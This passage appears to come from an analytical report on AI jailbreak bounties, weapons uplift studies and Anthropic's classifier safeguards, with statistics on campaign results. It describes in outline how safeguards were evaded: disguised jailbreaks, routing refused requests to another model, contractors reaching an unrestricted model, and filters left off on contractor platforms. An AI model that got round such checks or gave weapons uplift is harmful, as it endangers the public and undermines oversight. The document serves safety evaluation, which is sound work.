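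Anthropic was better placed to prove its side. It keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days, so it could have matched each screenshot to its logs and identified the model that produced each reply. It could also have named the public sources that contained the same information, or shown them to an independent expert if even the list was sensitive. SecurityWeek reports only the company's conclusions. Anthropic also said that a wider review of recent use had found no successful attempt to get dangerous content, but such a review is least likely to find the attacks that Anthropic's detection systems missed.

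The two sides were also using different definitions. Getting a model past a trained refusal is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if no classifier is involved. Anthropic reserved the word for attacks that defeat its core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon. Its launch announcement lists biology and chemistry among the subjects its classifiers cover but doesn't mention explosives, so there may have been no classifier to block a reply about explosives. Pliny could therefore have jailbroken Fable 5 in the ordinary sense without getting anything that would win a weapons bounty.

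Outsiders had little chance to check whether the model's answers were accurate. The government's order took it offline three days after its release. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that even independent organisations running ordinary tests could not fully evaluate the model, because it refused some prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some testers also withheld their own prompts because of the 30-day retention rule. The rule also sets a deadline for checking the logs, because Anthropic deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases.

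The dispute over Amazon's software findings that same month was easier to resolve, because Anthropic could give the same task to weaker models. In the one case where Fable 5 had written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anyone with the code and access to those models could repeat the comparison, because a program either has the flaw or doesn't. But nobody could responsibly settle a claim about explosives by following the instructions. An independent body with relevant experts, such as a government laboratory, could have compared Pliny's full transcripts with Anthropic's logs and published only its verdict. Without that, Anthropic's account of who wrote the outputs is more credible, because Anthropic had the logs, but the public has no good evidence on whether the answers were right.

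## Whether an answer is dangerous

An accurate answer about a weapon adds to the danger only if it helps someone do something they couldn't have done as easily without it. Researchers call this added help uplift and define it as a comparison. They take the same kind of person with the same goal, and ask how likely that person is to succeed with the model and without it:

uplift = P(success with the model) − P(success without the model)

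Some studies divide the two chances instead of subtracting them. The ratio is easy to quote but doesn't show the starting point, so a fourfold uplift could mean a rise from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%.

A model that accurately repeats a textbook gives almost no uplift to someone who owns the textbook. Anthropic's published grading method can't measure this uplift, because it compares a reply with what an unguarded model would have written, not with what the person could already find. Suppose an unguarded chatbot averages 10 points out of 12 on recipes for both a plain bun and a restaurant's own walnut loaf. A contestant gets 8 points' worth of the bun recipe, all of which a baker could find in a library cookbook. The contestant gets only 5 points' worth of the walnut loaf recipe, but the baker could find just one of those points elsewhere. The bun reply passes easily and gives the baker nothing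 new, while the walnut loaf reply barely passes and gives the baker 4 points' worth of new information.

### Without the model, but with what else?

Uplift also depends on what the comparison group is allowed to use. Most studies give that group internet access. Reflection AI, which releases models whose weights anyone can download, instead compared its model with another company's.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people with no scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a virus that once caused a pandemic. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and nobody worked without AI. An expert scored the plans on 14 weighted points. The rubric omitted several key points so that it would not itself be hazardous. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. Beam's users averaged 0.4 and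 Kimi's 6.6, but one Kimi user who scored 56 accounted for most of the difference.

Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't measure uplift, but it can set an upper limit on it. Beam's users scored 0.4 points on average and nobody can score below zero, so their average gain was at most 0.4 points. The conclusion is weaker for Kimi K3, since one novice in ten made a lot of progress with it. Refusals may also have lowered Beam's scores. In a separate test, Beam refused about 63% of requests related to catastrophic biological harm, and people who download a model's weights can train it to stop refusing.

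Comparing a model only with its rivals can hide the help that all of them give attackers. If two restaurants' chatbots leak the same sauce recipe, both owners can truthfully report zero uplift relative to the other's chatbot. Reflection AI makes this kind of comparison when it calls Beam's contribution to biological weapons capability immaterial "relative to the open-weight baseline". The comparison helps to decide whether releasing one more model makes matters worse, but measuring how much all the available models together have helped attackers requires a comparison with people who have no AI.

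### What novices gain on paper

The largest reported uplift comes from tasks that people do at a desk. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues tested 57 biology novices on eight sets of biosecurity-relevant problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a science background alternated between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47, who could program, each did longer computing tasks under one of the two conditions. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

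Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, though the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than when novices used them, which suggests that much of the gain came from novices passing on the model's answers. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

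Writing a whole attack plan is closer to what a real attacker would do. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a study led by Amazon that recruited 527 non-experts and assigned each to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. One group planned with internet search on the first day and revised the plan with a model on the second. Another had only internet search, and a third had the model from the start. The model was unnamed and had not yet been released. Specialists scored the plans without knowing who had used the model.

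Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale for both new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met that standard. Yet the specialists rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in some cases in all four subjects, from 19% of the biological cases to 69% of the chemical ones. The chemical result is the clearest evidence that good answers don't always produce material uplift, because the model often taught chemistry as well as an expert would and the plans still didn't improve enough to count.

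The standard is strict, however, which suits a researcher who wants to avoid false alarms better than a company that wants to avoid missing a danger. The non-scientific parts of chemical plans improved when people revised them, but not enough to pass both comparisons. Biology showed the least uplift of the four subjects, although it is the only one that Anthropic's and OpenAI's continuing bounties cover. A sponsor therefore can't assume that the model helps most in the subject it chose. This isn't a reason to switch the bounties to radiological weapons, because the study tested one model and a biological attack could do far more harm. After the developer added training and filtering aimed at the problem, a repeat test no longer found material uplift.

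In 2025, Anthropic's trials on acquiring biological weapons found notable uplift. According to Zhang and colleagues, this result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. They also note that earlier uplift studies had very small samples, for example 8 to 10 people.

### What novices gain in the laboratory

METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, recounts that by early 2025 the model o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on written questions about laboratory problems in their own specialities. Nobody knew whether a beginner could use the model's knowledge in a laboratory, and one of METR's researchers helped run a trial to find out.

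Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 novices into a group of 77 who could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and a group of 76 who could use only the internet. The novices worked alone in an equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Their tasks represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless materials. They had a goal for each task and a stock list that included things they didn't need, but no instructions.

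The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group, which had no AI (6.6%). The difference is far from significant, but too few people finished for the trial to show much about whether AI affects completion. The confidence interval runs from roughly a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they found, a trial of this size would fail to detect a doubling of the odds of success about 64% of the time.

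The AI group did better on other measures. About 69% of its members succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. Of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by more people in the AI group than in the other. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they devised afterwards, and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial therefore supports a modest benefit and is poor evidence of no benefit.

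Much of what the novices lacked was hard to put into words, such as how to keep cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether they were healthy. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. In the DNA task, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials, so people with AI ordered supplies sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that AI was helping, while the internet group became more convinced that it would have helped.

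| Study | Participants | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices, biology problems on paper and computer | AI or internet only | 4.16 times as accurate with AI |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts, attack plans | AI or internet search only | Material uplift for radiological weapons only |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices, laboratory work | AI and internet, or internet only | 5.2% finished with AI, 6.6% without |
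| Reflection AI | 20 novices, a laboratory plan | Beam or Kimi K3 | Average scores of 0.4 and 6.6; 17 people scored zero |

### Reading a winning set of answers

A bounty's question set resembles the tests in which AI helped most. The participant has to obtain a good written answer, but nobody has to carry it out. The laboratory trial suggests that much of the work may remain after that. Its models ran without safety classifiers and its tasks were harmless, so the AI group had roughly the help that a perfect universal jailbreak would give an attacker. Its members still rarely finished. A jailbreak that matches an unguarded model on every question can therefore earn the top reward without giving a novice much chance of success, at least with the models of mid-2025.

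An answer is most dangerous in the hands of someone who can already do the physical work and lacks only the knowledge. Better answers therefore don't always lead to more successes. Suppose 7 out of 100 amateur bakers have the skill to make a difficult pastry, and those seven can already find a good recipe. Giving all 100 a restaurant's recipe would improve many people's notes, but no more of them would succeed. If the seven skilled bakers had no recipe, giving them the restaurant's could lead to seven more successes.

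*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, similarly suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. It also suggests that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices because they ask more precise questions and can evaluate the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior biology experience changed the benefit, but they had excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, so their trial was unlikely to detect a difference. None of these trials measured how much a model helps a working biologist.

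Danger does not necessarily rise in proportion to uplift. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters expected the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak to double if a future repeat of the laboratory trial showed a fivefold uplift. These forecasts are opinions about a rare event, and the forecasters had also overestimated success rates in the original trial, predicting 12% without AI and 27% with it.

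The laboratory result is also the most likely to be out of date, because the models that misled people about DNA in 2025 were much weaker than those of late 2026. Anthropic blocked most biology on Fable 5 because its tests showed significant uplift, meaning capabilities that a malicious actor "could not find anywhere else". Hands-on skill still matters with a better model, but a model that correctly diagnoses failed experiments could help people acquire that skill, and only another laboratory trial would show how much.

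### A severity scale for software jailbreaks

After the suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic proposed a way to include uplift when rating a jailbreak. When the US government lifted its restrictions, Anthropic said the industry had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was.

Anthropic's resulting draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, covers only cyberattacks and has five levels: 0 (none), 1 (low), 2 (medium), 3 (high) and 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to get a provisional level.

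| Axis | What scores high | What scores low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Output as good as an expert's, or that greatly speeds up experts | Output that existing tools can already produce |
| Breadth | One technique that works on many targets and types of attack | A technique that works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | Works within a try or two, with little skill at prompting | Needs skilled prompting and many retries |
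| Discoverability | A technique that is already public | One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential |

Anthropic calls uplift "capability gain" here, and a zero on this axis ends the scoring at level 0. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain score, because an attacker who needs expertise to pick out the useful replies gains less from the model. Assessors may raise the provisional level, for instance if no fix is available soon, but they may not lower it.

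Anthropic illustrates the moving baseline with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. In its example, a jailbroken model that finds the flaw that month gets the more severe rating, on the assumption that no other tool could find it then. A present-day model that finds the same flaw is rated level 0, because every vulnerability scanner now detects Log4Shell and the capability gain is therefore zero.

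A weapons bounty could reward such a jailbreak. A technique that got full answers to every question would be universal and could earn the top reward, even if every answer were in public textbooks. The scale's approach would rate it 0. Paying for it might still be sensible, since the same technique may unlock more dangerous information when the sponsor releases a stronger model.

### Whether the scale would work for biology

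Discoverability would apply to biology with little change because it concerns the prompt, not the weapon. Breadth would also apply with little change, and it matters for the same reason that sponsors pay for universal jailbreaks.

Capability gain would be much harder to score. A company could give the same request to weaker models, as Anthropic did with Amazon's software findings, and see whether they write something similar, but this wouldn't show whether any of the answers work. A laboratory trial like Hong and colleagues' takes months, while a company with a live jailbreak has to decide within days how urgently to respond.

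A sponsor could do part of the work before a bounty opens. It could ask a few vetted people to research each question with only the internet and with the best rival models, then grade their answers on the same rubric as the participants' replies. In the bread example, this would show that the bun recipe is in the library and the walnut loaf isn't. The sponsor could then pay most for what people couldn't find. The method would measure uplift on paper, not in the laboratory, and more people would have to see the questions. But it would be much cheaper than a full trial, and it would correct the grading method's main weakness in judging danger.

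Assessors would need to split the ease of weaponization axis. A model can write a software attack that someone then runs, so the remaining effort may be mostly prompting. In biology, months of laboratory work may remain even if the jailbreak is easy to use. Counting that work would give nearly every biological jailbreak a low score on this axis, but ignoring it would leave out the obstacle that stopped most people in the laboratory trial. Assessors could score the prompting on this axis and the laboratory work under capability gain, by asking how much the answers help a person get through it.

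A zero would also be less reassuring for biological information than for a software flaw. Once a software flaw like Log4Shell is public, attackers know about it, but defenders can scan for it and install a patch. When dangerous biological information becomes public, a model that repeats it adds little, so the jailbreak's rating should fall. But the low rating would be a poor guide to the threat. The information stays dangerous because nobody can patch human bodies, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop and distribute than a software update.

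Anthropic's August 2026 announcement on Fable 5's biology safeguards contains no severity scale for jailbreaks. Gupta and colleagues' framework covers some of what such a scale would, for all four CBRN subjects, with a baseline and thresholds set in advance. But it is designed to rate a model after a study of hundreds of people, so a company couldn't use it to triage a single report.

### Five cases involving scientists

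Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five cases in which working scientists used its models for risky biology outside any test. The company withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, and said it does not assert that they intended harm.

| Case | Research | What Claude did | What the safeguards did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enhancing the chikungunya virus | Later edited some of the research documents | Blocked the original requests for help with a grant application |
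| 2 | Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing | Confined the researcher to weaker models |
| 3 | How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Drafted a complete grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
| 4 | Venom molecules, with painkillers as a stated goal | Helped build a catalogue and a design system | Left the work largely unimpeded |
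| 5 | Computational redesign of toxins | Helped with the research and co-wrote progress reports | Left the work largely unimpeded |

Anthropic explicitly estimates uplift only for the bird flu case. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but used Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5 because classifiers blocked such work on stronger models. Anthropic judged that Claude had mainly given clerical help with data analysis and study design, and that the uplift was limited and much lower than a more capable model would have provided. This is plausible given how weak those models were, but it is the company's own reading of the conversations, and there was no similar researcher working without Claude for comparison.

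The chikungunya case shows how hard it is to choose a baseline for real users. The researchers reached Claude through a platform designed to use a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. If that model answered well, getting past Claude's safeguards would have added little, although the researchers might still have gained a great deal from AI overall.

For an expert, uplift may be mostly time saved. The grant application in the third case covered the central hypothesis, the experimental design and the statistics, which could take a scientist weeks to write. A skilled virologist could presumably have written it unaided, so a measure that counted only new abilities would show almost no uplift. The same publication measures uplift in cyberattacks by speed, scale and depth, which would capture the time saved. Even so, many steps separate a grant application from a weapon, and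 writing the application faster doesn't necessarily speed up the laboratory work by as much.

Anthropic presents the cases as evidence that researchers linked to states of concern use its models for dual-use work and evade its controls to do so. It says they are not evidence that Claude is bringing biological threats closer. Anthropic wrote that evaluations show capability but can't show that anyone would use it for weapons, and offered the cases as the kind of real-world evidence that evaluations lack. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* incorrectly reports that limitation as applying to the cases.

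Most of the help in the last three cases would not have earned a bounty. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, so the classifier let through research on new toxins and an application framed around weakening a virus. The scientists had evaded the company's regional restrictions, but they didn't need a jailbreak to get the answers.

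## What a payout, or none, shows

Anthropic paid $95,000 in its first weapons bounty, although nobody found a universal jailbreak. Almost $3,000 went to participants who answered surveys about their hours, and the rest presumably rewarded partial successes. A payout can therefore mean that someone got a few half-detailed answers, or that one technique defeated the safeguards on every question. The participant may not have discovered the technique, since one aim of Anthropic's continuing programme is to give people a single legitimate channel for reporting jailbreaks that are already public.

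An unclaimed prize is no easier to interpret, because strong safeguards and half-hearted attacks produce the same result.

### What the campaigns found

About 800 people applied to the first bounty in 2024, and Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of them. They counted 183 as active, meaning those who sent at least 15 queries and had at least three blocked by the classifiers. From usage logs, they estimated that participants spent 4,720 hours attacking the system over two months, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic usually quotes a more cautious figure, over 3,000 hours. None of the 113 reports included passing answers to all ten questions.

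The system they attacked refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it too strict to release. A system that refuses so many requests would also leak little harmful information. The campaign showed that classifiers could withstand this much effort, but it didn't show that classifiers with a usable refusal rate could do the same.

The public demonstration of February 2025 probably used an improved version, which had raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in tests. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours. Nobody cleared all eight questions in the first five of the seven days, so a five-day demonstration would have ended without a winner. Four entrants cleared them in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four $55,000 in total.

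The count of 339 participants probably leaves out anyone who tried but failed the first question, because Anthropic's chart gives the same number for people who passed it.

Anthropic's later campaigns tested four successive designs, each with eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues report both universal jailbreaks and high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning more than five passing answers.

| System attacked | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks among them | High-risk finds per 1,000 queries (95% interval) |
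|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and replies | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.0187 (0.010 to 0.032) |
| One classifier that reads both together | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.0088 (0.001 to 0.032) |
| A cheap classifier, backed by a stronger one for suspicious chats | 569,000 | 5 | None as detailed as an unguarded model | 0.0088 (0.003 to 0.021) |
| Final system, which also reads the model's internal activity | 198,000 | 1 | None | 0.0051 (0.0001 to 0.028) |

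The intervals follow from the counts if finds occur at random and at a constant rate (a Poisson model). The final campaign took an estimated 1,736 hours.

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that more than 1,000 hours of attacks on Fable 5 had produced no universal jailbreak. Anthropic retrained the model's biology classifier after launch, so that result doesn't cover the retrained version.

### Anthropic's different counts

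Anthropic's counts of universal jailbreaks seem to contradict one another. Sharma and colleagues say their bounty produced none. In a 2026 post about the newer classifiers, Anthropic says a bounty on the first generation produced one. Cunningham and colleagues report four against what they call the last-generation system.

These statements are about different campaigns. The single universal jailbreak is most likely the winning entry in the public demonstration, which offered prizes and tested first-generation classifiers. It could also be the 2024 report that Sharma and colleagues blamed on a software error, but they had decided not to count it. The four came from attacks on a later version of the same design, which guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They probably date from Anthropic's May 2025 bounty, which used that model.

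Anthropic also wrote in its 2026 post that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak, but that claim applies only to the last system in the table. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that it had learned of jailbreaks through its bounty and outside testers, and that it was still fixing the most recent. A claim that nobody has found a universal jailbreak means little without the name of the system and a date.

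### What OpenAI has disclosed

OpenAI has not said in its announcements whether anyone has won its top prize. When it made its bounty permanent in July 2026, it gave no results from the rounds on ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 or GPT-5.5.

OpenAI normally publishes a system card, a document describing its safety testing, when it releases a model. The card for GPT-5.5 has a section on the bounty. But participants could keep attacking the model until 27 July, about three months after the bounty began, so a card published at release could not have included the final result.

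OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) is dated 9 July, the day OpenAI announced that its bounty would cover GPT-5.6. OpenAI therefore concluded that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risks before the bounty on that model could produce any evidence. Attacks on GPT-5.5 may have informed that conclusion, if the two models share safeguards.

Outside tests of OpenAI's models provide other evidence, but they measure different things. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts in a biology benchmark, while the best models refuse over 90%. The 66% is a share of separate requests, so it can't show whether one technique would work on a whole set of questions. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that British government testers found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on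 every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied. Because that test covered cyber queries, it doesn't show that the biology safeguards would have failed too.

### How much the counts can prove

Cunningham and colleagues conclude that a classifier that reads prompts and replies together is substantially more robust than two separate classifiers. Its discovery rate was less than half theirs, but the intervals in the table overlap almost entirely because two finds are too few to estimate a rate. If the two systems were equally robust, chance alone would produce a split at least this favourable to the newer one about 25% of the time.

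The three newer systems all read prompts and replies together, so their results can be combined to give better evidence. Attackers found 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries on those systems, compared with 13 in 695,000 on the older one. Chance would produce a difference this large in the newer systems' favour only about 4% of the time. That is moderate evidence that the new design helps, but the campaigns differed in other ways. Before testing the third system, Anthropic replaced four of the eight questions, raised the top reward and gave participants sample rubrics. The higher reward and the rubrics should have made attacks more successful, while the new questions could have been easier or harder.

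A result of zero also has a margin of error. If people find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of r per hour, the chance of finding none in T hours is

e^(−rT)

The chance of no find in T hours falls to 5% when the rate r is about 3/T. After 1,700 hours without a find, the data are therefore compatible with a rate as high as one find per 570 hours. For the 1,000 hours on Fable 5, the limit is about one per 330 hours.

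At 40 hours a week, 570 hours is about 14 weeks' work for one person, or about a week and a half for a team of ten. The true rate of success could be far lower, but 1,700 hours of failure can't rule out that a team of that size would succeed within two weeks.

Even that calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that every hour of attack is equally likely to succeed. Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Bounty participants had sent that system 569,000 queries without finding one.

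Suppose 99% of the hours in a campaign come from people who will never find a universal jailbreak, and 1% come from experts who find one every 20 hours on average. A campaign of 1,700 hours then contains only 17 expert hours and has about a 43% chance of ending with no universal jailbreak. If none is found, the sponsor would calculate an upper limit of one universal jailbreak per 570 hours, although experts average one per 20 hours.

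How the hours are divided among participants also matters. Active participants spent an average of about 26 hours each in the first bounty and about 11 in the public demonstration, but the only universal jailbreak against the second system in the table took its finder 100 hours. If a hundred people each give up after 17 hours, they spend 1,700 hours in total without anyone making a long attempt. An attacker prepared to spend months on a weapon could spend longer than that on the jailbreak.

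### What hours, queries and discovery times measure

The hours participants work measure how much human attention the safeguards withstood. Researchers estimate these hours from logs by dividing the day into short blocks and counting those in which a participant sent a message. This misses time spent thinking or experimenting on another model. Sharma and colleagues corrected for such errors by asking participants how long they had worked, but warn that these self-reports may have made their estimate too high.

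Queries are easier to count but harder to interpret. In the final campaign, participants sent about 114 queries an hour, many of them probably automated or small variations on earlier ones. If one participant writes a script that sends 50,000 useless variations, the discovery rate per query falls even though the safeguards haven't improved. To remove people who seemed to be using the free access for something else, Cunningham and colleagues excluded anyone whose queries the classifiers refused 5% of the time or less. That filter would not exclude a participant running such a script.

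Discovery time measures how long a successful participant worked before finding an attack. The people who found the four universal jailbreaks against the oldest system reported taking 27 hours on average. Discovery times omit participants who worked longer and found nothing, so they understate how hard the task is for a typical participant.

Cunningham and colleagues also compare the shortest discovery time for each system. The final system has the longest, at 30 hours, and they cite this as evidence of its robustness. But it had only one high-risk find, while the oldest system had 13. The fastest of 13 finds will usually be quicker than a single find, even if both systems are equally hard to break. The 30 hours are also slightly below the third system's average of 33. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that measures other than the discovery rate depend more heavily on how much testing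 took place.

The hours participants spent are the most useful of these figures to a sponsor estimating how much effort an attack would take, but only if the sponsor also publishes the hours spent by the most persistent participants. The average can't show whether anyone made a long attempt.

### What government experts find

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests developers' safeguards with its own specialists. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that they found universal jailbreaks in every system they tested, and that the time they needed to find biology jailbreaks rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a member of the AISI team, gives the times as about ten minutes and more than seven hours. These appear to be AISI's latest published figures for biology, and they are a year old.

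Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric". The team broke the earlier model with a public attack it already knew, so the ten minutes include no time spent discovering an attack. The seven hours don't include the two years the team spent developing its methods. A newcomer would presumably need much longer, which is one reason not to compare AISI's seven hours directly with the 27 or 100 hours that bounty participants reported. AISI may also have used different questions and a different standard for a full answer.

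Safeguards also vary greatly between companies and subjects. Davies says the latest models from different developers took the team from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. On one model, a biology jailbreak took around five hours, while jailbreaks for other harmful subjects took about ten minutes. A good result in one company's biology bounty is therefore little evidence about another company's model, or about the chemical questions the bounty has dropped.

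Government testers at AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have also changed how Anthropic builds its safeguards. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges to evade the company's detection methods. Anthropic says it responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of only patching the flaw.

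In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, the blogger thezvi (2026) concludes that AISI is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other channels, including the bounty. Anthropic also plans to improve its internal red-teaming until it outperforms all the bounty participants combined, which implies that the participants were still ahead of its own staff in August.

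An expert team's success should therefore count for more than an unclaimed prize. But unlike a small team, a bounty can run all year and attracts people with unusual approaches. Even a bounty that nobody wins gives the sponsor thousands of real attacks to study. Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of prompts from their bounty against different combinations of safeguards. About 14% succeeded against trained refusals alone, 2% when they added a classifier for prompts, and 0.5% when they added another for replies.

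A sponsor could also compare what the two groups find to estimate how many jailbreaks remain. Suppose a bounty finds ten techniques and a government team independently finds six, including three that the bounty also found. The capture-recapture method, which biologists use to estimate animal populations, would give a total of 10 × 6 / 3, or 20, so seven would remain unfound. If the two sets didn't overlap, the total could be much larger. The estimate would probably be too low because both groups would tend to find the easiest techniques. It can also be hard to decide whether two prompts use the same technique. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report says that many known jailbreaks exploit overlapping weaknesses, but it gives no figures.

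### How results enter the case for release

One universal jailbreak proves that a safeguard system can fail, while an unclaimed prize shows only that breaking the system takes at least a certain amount of effort. Bounty results are therefore better grounds for holding back a system than for approving it. Anthropic uses them for both, and generally runs a dedicated bounty to check significant changes to its classifiers before deploying them.

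The bounty is one part of Anthropic's argument that its models are safe to release. In May 2025 Anthropic listed it alongside vetting for users exempt from the classifiers, contractors who watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, and more powerful classifiers that look for jailbreaks in past conversations. By February 2026 the company had given less priority to searching past conversations because it had not found the results useful enough to act on. It therefore depends more on the bounty, outside testers and the contractors to learn which jailbreaks exist.

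Anthropic's February 2026 risk report focuses on universal jailbreaks that are highly effective and publicly known, meaning that an internet search for a term like "jailbreak" would easily find them. The company had predicted that such jailbreaks would be available on at most 10 to 20 percent of days, and it reported knowing of none since May 2025.

A jailbreak that a participant reports in confidence is not publicly known, so it doesn't count against this prediction, however long the company takes to fix it. Anthropic acknowledged that fixing the privately reported jailbreaks had taken longer than it had hoped. Some of the weaknesses it had paid people to find remained open while its main measure of risk stayed at zero.

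Private finds matter more for another scenario in the risk report, in which an attacker discovers a universal jailbreak alone. Anthropic considers this plausible but less likely, arguing that even extensive red-teaming finds only a limited number of such jailbreaks and that most appear to make the model much less capable. The claim about capability now looks weaker, because Zhu and colleagues found only small losses of accuracy in Anthropic's stronger models. The limited number is reassuring only if the bounty attracts people as skilled and persistent as the attacker.

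The prediction of one day in five to ten also assumes that an attacker needs help over weeks or months. If a jailbreak worked on one day in ten, at random, an attacker who had saved a list of questions would wait about ten days on average for a chance to ask them all.

In February the company judged that its models' contribution to catastrophic risk from known biological and chemical weapons was "very low but not negligible". In August it changed that rating to low.

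### What a bounty never tests

Participants in Anthropic's bounty attack one copy of the model by one route, using a special model name that the company gives them, so they don't test whether the classifiers are running elsewhere. Anthropic checks this separately by regularly sending identical test prompts to its own service and to Amazon's and Google's, which also offer its models.

Some users are allowed to work without the classifiers. In February 2026, one large life sciences company could have up to 10,000 of these exemptions, and a few hundred other people also had them. Anthropic also offers a version without required classifiers to people with US security clearances, on isolated government networks. Someone who stole an exempt company's access key wouldn't need a jailbreak. A bounty can't measure that risk, because the risk depends on how well Anthropic and its customers check people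 and protect their keys.

The largest gap in classifier coverage that Anthropic has disclosed involved contractors who rate and test its models' answers. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company's account in its August risk report. Anthropic began deploying models with the classifiers in May 2025, but the platforms these contractors used had no coverage until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most of these people could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors had vetted them, but many of the vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers that Anthropic plans for.

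The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer.

On average, more than 100 people a month attacked the classifiers through the bounty during this period. The four later campaigns in the table involved about 1.7 million queries in total. The contractors had nearly 80 times that many exchanges, with no classifier to get past. Better questions, higher rewards or more skilled participants would not have exposed the gap, because Anthropic gave participants a version with working classifiers.

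Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent through these platforms during the 11 months. According to Constantin, it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. This is fairly good evidence that nobody openly used the access to work on a weapon, but an AI reviewer could have missed a disguised request.

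A bounty's outcome is weaker evidence about an attacker with a cover story. Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. The role would have given them a legitimate reason to ask about weapons, and their transcripts would have looked like those of other red-teamers.

thezvi reports that Anthropic's main concern is that it may have made similar mistakes elsewhere. The August risk report describes one other case, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to get an access key for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier and more restricted model, and could then talk to it without restrictions. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low.

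## Who may take part and what may be published

Someone who could get hired as a red-teamer under false pretences could also apply to a bounty programme, so sponsors have to decide whom to admit and what participants may say afterwards.

### Open contests and vetted programmes

HackAPrompt's organisers admitted anyone who signed up. Learn Prompting's *Announcing HackAPrompt 2.0* (2025) asked people only to join a waiting list, and put CBRNE in the beginners' track alongside misinformation and hate speech. Learn Prompting says half the winners of its first contest had no experience in AI, cybersecurity or red-teaming. An open contest can therefore find talented people companies would not have thought to invite, but it also shows its tasks to every entrant and pays entrants to collect the answers.

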